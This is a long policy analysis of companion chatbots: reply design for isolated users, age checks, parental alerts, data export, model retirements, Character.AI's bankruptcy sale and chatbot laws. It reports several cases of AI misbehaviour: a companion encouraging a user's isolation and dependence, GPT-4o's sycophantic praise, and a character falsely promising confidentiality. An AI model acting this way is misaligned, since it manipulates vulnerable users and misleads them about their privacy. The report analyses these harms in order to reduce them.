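The companion could tell him that it will always be there and that he doesn't need people who fail to understand him. He might feel better that night, and he would probably rate the reply highly. But the company can't promise that, and the reply presents his isolation as a kind of loyalty. The reply resembles what Qwen wrote to the withdrawn user before Lu and colleagues capped the model's activations.

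A badly designed safeguard might make the chatbot reply that it is an AI, cannot be his friend, and recommends a mental health professional. Each statement would be defensible, but the reply would treat the man's embarrassing admission as a symptom and close the subject. If Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right, he could end the evening lonelier than he began it. He might also move to an app with fewer safeguards.

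A better reply would respond to what he said and then make it a little easier for him to contact another person. The companion could say that the evenings sound hard since the move and that it is glad talking helps. It could add that it is an AI and can't meet him for a coffee or notice if he stops turning up. Then it could ask about someone specific, such as the old colleague he mentioned last week, and offer to help him write that person a two-line message now.

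OpenAI's sample reply to a user who prefers AI to real people takes a similar approach. It warmly tells the user that the chatbot is there to add to what they get from other people, not replace it, which assumes they get something from other people. The reply ends by asking what makes talking to the chatbot feel easier. The answer could be useful, for instance if the user fears being judged, but the question keeps the conversation on the chatbot and doesn't suggest anyone they could contact.

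His next message matters more than the first reply. If he says that the colleague never answers, repeating the advice would be nagging, and it would be better to suggest something that doesn't depend on one person, such as a weekly class. If he says there is no point in anything, the conversation may have become a crisis. And if the companion has spent two months telling him that nobody understands him as it does, the new reply will sound like a breakup, and the companion would have to admit that it had claimed too much.

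This comparison is based on judgment and indirect evidence. A provider could test it by randomly varying which reply people get, leaving out the obviously harmful one, and asking them a few weeks later whether they had seen or called anybody.

### Whether protective limits take help away

Adults may reasonably object that a company has no business deciding how much comfort they get or from whom. Fraser and colleagues find that AI companions often complement human relationships, and that people turn to these companions in periods of stress, loss or limited access to others. They also find little support for the stereotype of the socially deficient user. A commenter on *AI craziness mitigation efforts* argues that preventing attachment may suit the AI company but could be a real loss to people with no other relationships.

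*Chatbots as social companions* (2023) describes how a sanction intended to protect children instead caused large-scale harm to another group, users of a companion chatbot who were vulnerable to mental and relational crisis. These users had done nothing wrong, and nothing replaced what the limit took away.

The objection is weaker against some limits than others. Users lose nothing they asked for if a rule stops a chatbot from guilt-tripping them when they say goodnight, sending notifications they didn't request, or lying about having feelings when they sincerely ask. A cap on how long an adult may talk, or a ban on romantic role-play, does override a choice, so it needs better evidence of harm than hours of use can provide.

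Some people also want protection from their own habits. Knox and colleagues distinguish between serving what a person wants now and serving what they want to want. Their example is a smoker who wants a cigarette but also wants to quit. A companion user faces the same conflict if they ask on Sunday for the app to stop at midnight, then plead on Tuesday for another hour. Enforcing the Sunday request is less paternalistic than imposing a limit the company chose, provided the user can still change the limit at a calmer moment.

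How a provider introduces limits matters for people who have no alternative to a companion. The provider could apply a new limit to new accounts first, give existing users notice, and reduce the companion's displays of affection gradually. It could also keep the support that people use on bad nights while removing the features that make it hard to leave. These measures would not give a housebound person human company, which would have to come from a visitor, a phone line or a neighbor.

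## Age checks and parental controls

The case against time limits on companion chatbots is much weaker for an 11-year-old than for an adult. But a provider can treat children differently only if it knows which users are children, and many providers have relied on users to state their own age. The alternatives are all forms of age assurance, a term for any method of establishing a user's age or age range. They differ in how often they are wrong and how much they reveal about everyone else, including the adults the limits don't apply to.

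### How a provider can establish someone's age

With self-declaration, the user enters a birth date or ticks a box. Only the provider learns the answer, and a child can lie. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, concludes that this method burdens almost nobody but does not verify age.

Identity documents are more reliable. ChatGPT users who verify their age this way photograph a passport or driver's license and take a selfie, and an outside company, Persona, checks the birth date and compares the faces. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on a birth date or an age estimate, but not the images. Adults without documents fail the check, and stored documents can leak. The law firm Kelley Drye's guide *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*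 cites a data breach at the chat service Discord as an example.

Face-based age estimation software guesses a user's age from a selfie without needing to identify them. The company running the check sees the face, and the chatbot's provider may get only the result. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, cites a 99.3% success rate with 13- to 17-year-olds for one such service, Yoti. ITIF doesn't give the age threshold used to flag users, and the figure means little without it. Software that flags everyone who looks under 25 will catch nearly every 16-year-old, along with many 22-year-olds. If it flags only those who look under 18, it will miss many 17-year-olds.

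A provider can also predict age from how someone uses their account. OpenAI's model looks at signals such as general topics of conversation, the times of day a person is active and how long the account has existed. *Our approach to age prediction* also lists the user's stated age. Users don't have to upload anything, but the provider has to analyze adults' habits as well as children's. The model might also mistake an adult for a child, such as a teacher who asks about algebra homework every afternoon.

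The operating system or app store can also send apps a user's age range. A parent enters a child's birth date once, when setting up a phone, and the phone passes the range to each app. The company behind the operating system learns the birth date, but the chatbot's provider learns only the range. The range will be wrong if someone entered a false date or if a child uses a parent's device.

Cryptographic proof could reveal even less. An organization that already knows a person's age, such as a bank or government office, puts a digitally signed record on their phone. When a chatbot provider requests proof of age, the phone generates a mathematical proof that the record shows an age over 18, without disclosing the person's name or birth date. The provider can check that the signature is genuine. Depending on the design, the issuer may learn which service made the request. The method can't verify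 that the person holding the phone is its owner, and it excludes people who can't get a record.

### The two kinds of error

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 10% of them minors, and its age predictor correctly flags 90% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults.

| | Flagged as a minor | Treated as an adult |
|---|---|---|
| Minors | 9 million | 1 million |
| Adults | 4.5 million | 85.5 million |

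The age predictor classifies 94.5% of users correctly, but a third of the people it flags as minors are adults. As with crisis alerts, catching more of the million minors it misses would mean wrongly flagging more adults.

OpenAI's age predictor reportedly misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. The figure comes from The Decoder, which was relaying a Wall Street Journal report from before ChatGPT for Teens existed. The Decoder also gives an estimate of 100 million underage weekly users, which would mean roughly 12 million teenagers were treated as adults. There is no matching figure for adults treated as teenagers, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes complaints from some of them.

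When OpenAI moves an adult into the teen version of ChatGPT, it sends them an email and a prompt to verify their age. They can keep using the account in the meantime. To verify it, they open the age setting and send Persona a selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. If Persona confirms that they are 18 or older, OpenAI removes the restrictions and stops running age prediction on the account.

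This appeal process is workable, but people must give up the privacy that age prediction was supposed to protect. If 80% of the 4.5 million adults in the example appealed successfully, 3.6 million people would have sent an outside company a selfie or identity document because a model wrongly classified them as minors based on their habits. The other 900,000 would stay restricted. Appeals can also let minors through. If 2% of the 9 million flagged minors passed the selfie check, 180,000 of them would regain access to the adult version.

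A company that judges its age predictor by complaints will tend to make it too lenient, because adults complain when it restricts them by mistake, but a 15-year-old whom it treats as an adult has no reason to.

### What companies did, and what testers found

In 2025 Character.AI ended open-ended chat for users under 18. Meta bars teenagers from its AI characters unless a parent approves, according to ITIF. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026) describes a separate version for anyone who gives an age of 13 to 17 or whom the system predicts to be under 18. It filters sensitive content and suggests breaks. The model should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents who link their account to their child's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive some safety alerts.

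All of these depend on identifying which users are minors. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues, 2026) tested what five popular chatbots did when a user seemed to be under 13, an age group that their providers generally prohibit. In 1,050 experiments around the turn of 2026, the researchers sent messages written as a child might write them, then asked the chatbot to guess the user's age. When the messages had stated an age, birthday or school grade, the guesses were 93% to 99% accurate. When there were only hints, such as a favorite cartoon, accuracy rose from 19% to 42% as the hints accumulated. None of the chatbots blocked the user, and some replied with emojis and slang while insisting that the user wasn't a child.

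A chatbot's guess at a user's age is separate from the provider's age-prediction system, so the audit can't show how accurate those systems are. It does show that the providers were not acting on plain statements such as "I am 9 years old." Hints about age would be a poor basis for blocking a user on their own.

The same gap appeared in ChatGPT after the teen version launched. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), by the Youth AI Safety Institute of the family advocacy group Common Sense Media, rated the product an unacceptable risk after more than 4,000 test prompts. Fowler's *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026) gives an inside account of the same test. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults, mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Eventually they wrote repeatedly that they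 were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their age in its replies, but the accounts never moved to the teen version.

A week may be too short for a predictor that relies partly on account history, so the test doesn't measure its long-run error rate. But a system shouldn't need months of history to respond to someone who keeps writing that they are 13.

The testers had run the same prompts on teenagers' accounts before the launch, so they could compare the results. ChatGPT refused sexual role-play, and it now more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. But among prompts that clinicians thought called for a crisis resource, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in the same weeks, so the teen version may not be the cause. OpenAI replied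 that the testing did not reflect how its teen safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch story.

### California's age signal

From January 2027, California's Digital Age Assurance Act will make the phone or computer the main source of age information. GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) reproduces the latest amendments to the Act. Whoever sets up a device's account must enter the main user's age or birth date. The operating system converts this to one of four ranges: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over. When someone downloads and opens an app, its developer must request the range. From then on, the law treats the developer as knowing the user's age range, even if the developer ignores it.

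If the developer's own information is "clear and convincing" evidence that a user is a different age, the developer must rely on that information instead. The act's examples involve a parent who gives an age for a child's profile. The act doesn't settle whether a chatbot's developer has such evidence when a user writes several times that they are 13 but their phone indicates an adult, so a court may have to decide.

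The act does not require anyone to check what the account holder typed, so the signal is still self-declaration. It is probably a better kind, because a parent setting up a phone has less reason to lie than a child who wants to use an app. But a child who sets up their own device can still lie, and would then appear as an adult in every app on it.

Legislators dropped a plan to extend the system to browsers and websites. For people who use a chatbot in a browser, California's 2026 companion chatbot law, known as Adam's Law, instead applies a standard from the state's social media law. Draft rules under that standard accept facial age estimates, government identification and cryptographic proof, but not self-declaration (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). A teenager might therefore have to show their face to use a chatbot's website but do nothing to use its app.

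Adam's Law, most of which takes effect in July 2027, lets providers choose between determining each user's age and giving every user the protections meant for children. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), which carries the law's text, shows that the second option doesn't entirely remove the need for age checks. A child's default settings turn off push notifications and memory between conversations, and limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day. A provider that protects everybody can't change those settings for a user unless it actually knows that the user is not a child, so an adult who wants a companion to remember yesterday's conversation would still have to prove their age. The second option might suit a service that people use briefly for practical questions, but few companion apps could accept these limits.

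### Alerts to parents

OpenAI alerts parents with linked accounts in what it calls limited high-risk situations, but does not show them the conversation. Common Sense Media tested these alerts in November 2025 and found that they took from 24 to more than 48 hours to arrive, and that some never came, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*.

The 2026 test went worse. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, in conversations lasting up to an hour, and none of the linked parent accounts received an alert. The four alerts that arrived came from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI said afterward that alerts can take several hours to start working after accounts are linked, but Fowler reports failures well after that.

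Waiting for more evidence before alerting parents reduces false alarms, but it makes an alert least likely after a child's first disclosure, when the parent may know nothing about the problem. A parent who has linked the accounts may assume that no alert means no problem, and so be worse off than one who never relied on alerts.

Telling a parent can sometimes put a child in danger. Suppose a 15-year-old writes that he wants to die because his father beats him, or because his parents would throw him out if they learned he was gay. An alert that quotes him could get him beaten or thrown out. Even a general warning that he may be at risk could lead his father to demand his phone.

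Adam's Law partly provides for this. When a provider finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent, connect the child directly to a crisis line, or both. It may notify the parent only if doing so does not risk serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child about the notification. This lets a provider choose the crisis line for the boy in the example, if it has noticed what he said about his father. Separately, once a provider knows that a child has seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations, it must notify a parent "if practicable". That clause does not repeat the exception for dangerous homes.

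Providers can reduce the risk by explaining the alerts when a teenager links an account, leaving the reason out of the message, and offering the crisis line first whenever a parent appears to be part of the problem. Some teenagers who know about the alerts will say less, but secret alerts would probably damage trust more once teenagers found out.

### Exclusion, a teenage version or parental supervision

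Excluding minors makes every age-check error more serious. In the earlier example, 4.5 million adults would lose the whole service, not just some features, until they proved their age. The million minors the check missed would get a product designed on the assumption that no children use it. ITIF also objects that bans would cut young people off from round-the-clock support. This objection is weaker for a romantic companion, which a 13-year-old has little need for, than for a general chatbot that also helps with homework.

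If a provider has a teenage version, mistakes about a user's age do less harm, so it can flag more accounts. But the teenage version has to be safer than the one it replaces. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky call separate, age-appropriate versions the right direction for minors. After testing ChatGPT for Teens, the same institute asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it could show that the protections worked. That request was about this product and is consistent with supporting teenage versions in general.

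Parental supervision allows for differences between families and between children of the same age, but it needs a parent with the time and knowledge to use it. In an earlier assessment, Common Sense Media pointed out that ChatGPT's controls help only if parents know they exist, link the accounts and get their teenager's permission. Some parents don't know that their teenager uses a chatbot.

The defaults in Adam's Law handle absent parents better than most controls do, because the strict settings stay on unless a parent links an account and loosens them. A teenager whose parents never look at the settings therefore gets the most protection, at least if the provider has the teenager's age right. The best arrangement is probably a version for teenagers with strict defaults that parents can adjust, with teenagers excluded only from products built around romance or sex.

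### Privacy, speech and the case for checking

ITIF argues that mandatory age checks force adults to give up anonymity to read and write lawful material, and shut out people who have no identification or won't show it. It also doubts that anyone can separate prohibited conversations from permitted ones as clearly as such laws require. A rule against sexual conversations with minors might lead a cautious company to block a 16-year-old's questions about sexual orientation. ITIF also opposes making companies collect children's conversation logs for parents to see, since the same teenager might have turned to a chatbot because the subject felt unsafe to raise at home. EFF, a digital rights group, warned that California's age-signal law could lead to more identity checks, face scans and data breaches. It dropped its opposition to the 2026 amendments after legislators left out browsers and exempted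 open-source operating systems.

Supporters of age checks reply that without them, children get the adult product by default. The California committee's analysis describes an internet where users are presumed to be adults unless something shows otherwise. An age range sent by a phone reveals far less than a passport, and the act forbids developers from requesting more information than they need or sharing the age range for other purposes.

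ITIF prefers a "child flag" that parents switch on and apps must check, with no change to adults' devices. This protects adults' privacy better than California's system, which collects an age for every new device account. But apps would treat children as adults if their parents never switched on the flag, and those children may be the least supervised.

The two sides disagree least about children who say how old they are. A provider can respond to a user who writes "I am 11 years old" without a face scan or a new database. It could ask a follow-up question, switch on the protections immediately, and let adults appeal if they were joking or quoting a child. The audits suggest that several of the largest providers were not doing even this, and it would be reasonable to require it before asking every adult for a passport.

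## How users can adjust, leave or challenge a chatbot

An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager can appeal. Without going to court, users can also change how a chatbot talks to them, delete what it has stored, copy their conversations, cancel, or complain to a regulator. These options work reasonably well for someone who has lost interest in a chatbot, but they help much less when someone is attached to one, because most of what that person wants to keep is on the company's computers.

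### Settings and legal rights

ChatGPT users can write custom instructions, such as "don't flatter me", which the software adds to the model's input. Replika users can choose their companion's relationship status and edit the facts it has stored about them. On Character.AI, many people chat with a character that a stranger created and can rewrite. On all three services, the company's instructions can limit the effect of users' settings.

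A chatbot's memory can be harder to clear than it looks. ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from the chats they came from, so someone who wants to remove a mention of a divorce has to delete both the memory and the chat. Leaving a service also takes separate steps, because deleting the app from a phone doesn't cancel the subscription, and canceling the subscription doesn't delete the chats.

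The table separates users' legal rights from the settings a company chooses to offer and can remove whenever it likes. The European rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which normally gives a company one month to respond to a request. California's privacy law gives the larger companies it covers 45 days. China's rules go further on leaving a service and on data.

| What the user wants to do | Optional feature | Legal right |
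|---|---|---|
| Change the persona | Custom instructions, character settings | No general right |
| See stored facts | Memory page | Access to personal data (EU, California) |
| Correct or delete facts | Edit and delete buttons | Correction and deletion, with exceptions (EU, California) |
| Take a copy of chats | Export button | A portable copy of some data (EU, California) |
| Contest a restriction | Appeal form | Human review of some significant automated decisions (EU) |
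| Report harm | Report button, thumbs-down | Complaint to a data protection authority, which must report the outcome (EU) |

The right to human review covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and losing access to a companion probably wouldn't qualify. Americans can report a company to the Federal Trade Commission or their state's attorney general, but the Commission uses reports to decide what to investigate and doesn't settle individual disputes. A complaint under data protection law has to concern personal information, so the data protection authority may have little power to help someone whose companion discouraged them from seeing friends, even if the grievance is serious.

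Deletion has limits too. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes Character.AI's policy that users can delete their accounts from a profile page. But according to ConductAtlas' *Popular Characters Retention After Account Deletion*, the company may keep a public character running after its creator leaves if other people use it. Those people can then keep using the character, but its creator may have based it on something private. Courts can also override deletion, as in 2025, when a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted. The order stood for several months.

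### What an export contains

Suppose the woman who talks to Maya, the film-loving companion, wants to move Maya to another app. She requests an export and gets a file of their conversations.

| Part of the companion | Usually in the export? |
|---|---|
| Text of the conversations | Yes |
| The user's own instructions and stored memories | Sometimes |
| The company's hidden persona instruction | No |
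| The underlying model | No |
| Anything the system learned from users' ratings | No |
| Rules for choosing memories and timing messages | No |

If they exchanged 2,000 words a day for two years, the file holds about 1.5 million words, which may be more than the new model can read at once. She would have to choose the conversations that best show Maya's character and summarize the rest. The new model could then imitate Maya's jokes and recall the job interview, but it would respond in its own way to anything the old conversations don't cover, such as a death in the family.

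She couldn't use her legal rights to get the missing parts. The GDPR's right to a portable copy covers personal data that she provided. European regulators interpret this to include records of her activity, but not conclusions the company has drawn about her. Maya's persona instruction is mostly information about Maya, and the company can treat it as a trade secret.

### Why the threat of leaving does little

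In most markets, customers who can leave also protect those who stay, because a company that treats people badly loses money. Zhang and colleagues' survey of Character.AI users showed that many people do leave companion apps, but the people most affected by a bad change are probably the least willing to go. Someone who leaves Replika loses their companion, unlike someone who switches email providers and can still write to the same friends.

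Fraser and colleagues argue that as providers gain more control over artificial intimacy, they also gain new ways to control users through it. For example, a company could double its price and expect its most attached users to pay. It could also change the companion, as Replika did.

### Replika's change in 2023

In February 2023 Replika stopped its companions from engaging in erotic role-play, which had been one of the app's attractions for paying users. Companions that had been affectionate for months began to deflect or change the subject. Users got no advance notice, and no setting restored the old behavior. Italy issued its order against the company the same month. In late March, after strong protests, Replika let people who had joined before February 1 return to the earlier version.

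De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues used the change as a natural experiment in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). They found that it led users to feel their companion had lost its identity. The more strongly users felt this, the more they mourned the old companion and the less they valued the new one. Further experiments supported the link. Replika users also reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn losing it more than losing various other products.

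People who protest online are probably more upset than most users, and grief soon after an update doesn't prove lasting harm to health. But some Replika users felt that someone was gone because their companions' behavior had changed, even though Replika hadn't deleted the companions' names or the users' chats. This is a problem for plans to make companions portable, because an export preserves the names and chats but may not preserve the behavior.

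Replika later restored the role-play to its longest-standing adult users, which also weakens any claim that safety required removing it for everyone. Those users were likely to be the most attached, so the company had little reason to give it back to them if it thought the role-play was dangerous for adults.

### The two withdrawals of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu the same day. The company wanted to replace a confusing list of models with one system that would choose how much reasoning to use for each question. Users kept their old chats, but a different model now answered. Many complained that GPT-5 was colder, and some described losing a friend or partner. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying users would get GPT-4o back. He admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued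 some of GPT-4o's qualities, and promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. The company said it was doing so because very few users still chose the model each day and newer models offered more of the warmth and control over tone that people had asked for. Users protested again, and some pointed out that they would lose a companion the day before Valentine's Day.

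Two weeks' notice was much better than none, but it was still short for someone who had talked to the model every night for a year. Free users had received no reprieve in August. In effect, OpenAI had made continued access a paid feature, although the users least able to pay may include some of the most isolated.

GPT-4o's record of sycophancy was a good reason to retire it, but OpenAI's announcement emphasized usage and better replacements. A company that removes a model for safety reasons should tell its users so. Someone whom GPT-4o had convinced that they had made a great discovery would learn from a safety notice, but not from a notice about low usage, that its praise was unreliable.

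### Character.AI's bankruptcy and the sale of chats

GPT-4o's users lost a model but their chats stayed with the same company, whereas Character.AI's users could have lost their companions and had their private chats pass to a buyer. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In its notice to users, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company promised to continue the service for the time being but warned that the platform would close if no suitable buyer came forward. Smalley reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026) that the app had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it.

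Those users had received conflicting information about privacy. The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called Character.AI's privacy policy "ambiguous" about selling chats. But when asked whether conversations were private, a chatbot on the service called itself "a safe, confidential space". *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a therapist character that promised, though it had no power to ensure this, that anything a tester shared would stay between the two of them.

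The company's earlier promises matter legally. Under American bankruptcy law, a company whose policy forbids transferring personal information can sell it only in line with that policy, or after a privacy ombudsman is appointed and a judge approves the sale. According to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), the court ordered such an appointment at the states' urging, and the US Trustee chose Lucy Thompson, a data privacy expert. Thompson advises the court on how a sale would affect users' privacy but doesn't act for individual users.

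The early sale documents gave users little protection. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reports that the draft contract included none of the nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set. The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it. Its November 16 contract required a court order allowing chats to move without anyone's further consent. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, adds that Character.AI's assurances about consent and age checks would lapse when the sale closed.

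On November 23, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject these terms. The sale included chats from more than 21 million US accounts, linked to IP addresses and to risk scores for users the company had flagged, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Minors held more than 2.1 million of those accounts. The buyer would not have had to honor deletion requests and could have resold the data. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that Character.AI also sought to keep the bidder's financial backer secret. The judge made the company name the backer, Octave Advisors, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

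The same bidder won the December auction on different terms, which Character.AI set out in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

| Term | November contract | December 2 announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $10 million in cash, plus some liabilities | Over $32 million in cash and other value |
| Adults' accounts and chats | Move without further consent | Move with the platform, so users keep access |
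| Minors' accounts and data | Included in the sale | Not transferred |
| Buyer's privacy duties | None beyond existing law | A stated commitment to "high safety and privacy standards" |

The new price includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is separately paying $20 million for some assets, including a permanent license to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. The court is due to consider both deals on December 7 and 8, and Character.AI expects to complete them around December 31.

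Leaving out minors' data is a substantial improvement, but it depends on the company knowing who is a minor. If a 15-year-old registered as 21 and no age check caught it, the company would transfer their chats along with those of adults. The states also objected to selling chats that people wrote as minors, whatever their age now. A 19-year-old may have confided far more at 15 than since, but the announcement excludes only the accounts of users who are currently under 18. The announcement also gives no deadline for deleting the records excluded from the transfer.

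The sale also includes the company's AI models. If Character.AI trained them on minors' conversations, the buyer would get something learned from those conversations even though it did not get the accounts. Jones wants the court to pause the sale of both data and models until it knows how the company obtained them. But a pause could harm users, because a bankrupt company may run out of money to keep the service going.

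### Remedies for changes and closures

Advance notice takes little effort and gives people time to save their chats, tell a friend what is happening, or find other support. Companies can also reduce access gradually. Character.AI announced on October 29, 2025, that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by November 25 (Nolan, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, 2025). Teenagers could chat for up to two hours a day at first, and the limit shrank until the ban, according to *Character ai under 18 chat ban*, techyes' copy of a report in The Verge. Neither company set up a comparison that would show whether those teenagers coped better than Replika's users did.

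A law could require companies to export a chatbot's persona text and stored memories along with the chats. That would give users enough to rebuild a simple fictional character in another app, but it would not have satisfied the users who felt that their Replika companions had become someone else. A standard export file would also make it easier to carry a delusional spiral from one app to the next.

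When a chatbot company changes hands, the buyer should be allowed to use old chats only to provide the service to the person who wrote them. The buyer would have to ask users before training on their chats or sharing them, and delete the chats of users who hadn't returned within a set time. Privacy advocates might prefer that the company delete all chats, but this would take companions away from people who never asked for protection, many of whom would probably have agreed to the transfer. Such limits have some precedent. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt, the winning bidders accepted new limits on the use of its customers' DNA data, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction for Genetic Data* (2025).

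An independent complaint body could review suspensions, failed deletions and harmful conversations without users having to sue. Its main difficulty would be the number of complaints. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users complained each week, the body would receive 8,000 cases a week. It could do more good by looking for patterns in the complaints and ordering companies to fix the causes, but it would need access to their records. Thompson's role shows that independent review can work at short notice, although the role was created only because of a bankruptcy.

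Users also need somebody to represent them when a company decides what to change. In bankruptcy, a committee can represent creditors, but users of a free chatbot are usually owed nothing, so they don't qualify. State attorneys general partly filled this role for Character.AI's users, but their priorities differ from those of many users. The states argued that nobody should take over the platform without legal safeguards, while an attached user may mostly want it to stay open. A user panel could explain what people would miss and how much notice they need. It shouldn't have a veto, because the people most eager to join would include those most attached to the model.

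### When continuity would keep a harmful model running

The hardest case is a model that is harming some of the people who would grieve for it. Suppose 100,000 people are attached to a model that seriously harms 10 of them each week. Removing it overnight would seriously harm 100 people, and giving advance notice would spare 50 of them. But each week of notice would allow the model to harm 10 more. On these invented numbers, notice is worth giving for up to five weeks. If the model were ten times as harmful, the limit would be half a week.

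The calculation assumes that any length of notice helps equally, and nobody knows the real rates for GPT-4o or any other model. It still shows why one fixed notice period would be a mistake. A company retiring a safe model to save money could reasonably give several months' notice, but one that finds its chatbot encouraging suicide should stop that behavior the same day.

A provider can stop a companion's dangerous behavior without ending everything at once. It could block the dangerous replies immediately, keep the companion's name and memories, and leave old chats readable after the model is withdrawn. It could also move users to a safer model, starting with those who seem to be in danger. Replika's experience suggests that people would still notice the change and some would grieve. That is a reason to warn them and offer human support, but attached users have a much stronger claim to a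 decent ending than to keeping the same model indefinitely.

Providers have the most options for avoiding this conflict before users become attached. They could tell new users that the model will change, commit to a minimum notice period for ordinary model retirements, and set aside money to keep the service running through an orderly closure. Character.AI's users had to depend on an auction for that.

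## Laws on companion chatbots

Until mid-2025, companion chatbots fell almost entirely under general laws on privacy, consumer protection and online safety. After several widely reported suicides, Australia, California and New York introduced enforceable chatbot rules between August and November 2025. By July 2026, 12 American states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. California and New York have since each passed a second, much stricter law.

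Fraser and colleagues sort rules on companion chatbots by what they act on. "Locks and blocks" keep some users out, usually children, or keep some content out of a chatbot's replies. Relational measures act on the relationship between user and chatbot, for example by making the chatbot remind people that it isn't human. Accountability measures make a company assess its risks, report to a regulator or answer to people it has harmed. They think a good law would combine all three, and found that none of the regimes they studied fully did so as of 2025. Adam's Law, which California passed in September 2026, comes closer to combining them, though only for children.

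### Which chatbots the laws cover

Whether a law on companions covers ChatGPT depends on whether it defines them by their purpose, their abilities or the harm they could produce.

The CHAT Act, a bill in Congress, defines companion chatbots by their purpose. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill as introduced covers software whose main purpose is to act like a friend, companion or therapist, or to imitate emotional contact in some other way. That would include Replika but almost certainly not ChatGPT. In the British survey of people who had turned to AI for company, only 5% had used a product designed for that purpose, so the bill's definition would exclude most of the conversations that worry legislators.

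New York's 2025 law is harder to interpret. It exempts tools "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency, research or technical help, and OpenAI could argue that this describes ChatGPT. Fraser and colleagues consider it unsettled whether the law covers ChatGPT but think it should, partly because OpenAI's chief executive has said that ChatGPT may "act like a friend".

California's 2025 law, SB 243, defines companion chatbots by what they can do. It covers systems that give humanlike replies, can meet a person's social needs, and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts productivity tools only if they are "used only for" such purposes, so ChatGPT is not exempt. Eichen and Leong read the definition as requiring an ability to recall past conversations. A chatbot without that ability might therefore fall outside the law, however long a single conversation lasted.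 The copy of the law published by the law firm Sidley also shows an exemption for voice-activated speakers, but only if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses. A speaker could lose this exemption if its maker added memory and a warmer personality.

Australia's code covers services that could generate or give access to harmful material, including chatbots, pornography sites and file hosting, whether or not they offer companionship. It applies to both ChatGPT and Replika. A companion chatbot that never produced anything sexual or violent could have few duties under the code, even if it made its users very dependent.

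New York's second law, S9051B, has the widest definition. It covers any generative AI that people can talk to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". A customer service bot or research assistant is exempt only if it can't respond on other subjects. The coding tutor that the student began confiding in therefore counts as a companion in New York if it can discuss private troubles at all. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) found no ruling on whether the law covers general-purpose chatbots, but the text makes it hard to argue that it doesn't.

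| Law | Chatbots covered | Main duties | Enforcer | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Able to sustain a relationship | Crisis protocol, disclosure, annual reports | Injured users | January 2026 |
| California, Adam's Law | Same definition | For children: risk assessment, strict defaults, banned behaviors, audits | Public prosecutors and injured children | January 2027; most duties July 2027 |
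| New York, 2025 law | Companions, with an exemption for productivity tools | Crisis protocol, regular reminders | Attorney general | November 2025 |
| New York, S9051B | Nearly any conversational AI | Age checks; 12 kinds of feature banned for minors | Attorney general | January 2027 |
| Colorado, HB 26-1263 | Public conversational AI services | Age estimation; protections for minors | Attorney general | January 2027 |
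| Australia's code | Services able to produce harmful material | Risk assessment, age checks or content limits, reports | eSafety Commissioner | March 2026 |
| EU AI Act | AI systems generally | Disclosure; no seriously harmful manipulation | National authorities | Manipulation February 2025; disclosure August 2026 |
| China's measures | Humanlike interactive AI | Rules on dependence, minors, crises, exit and data | Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies | July 15, 2026 |

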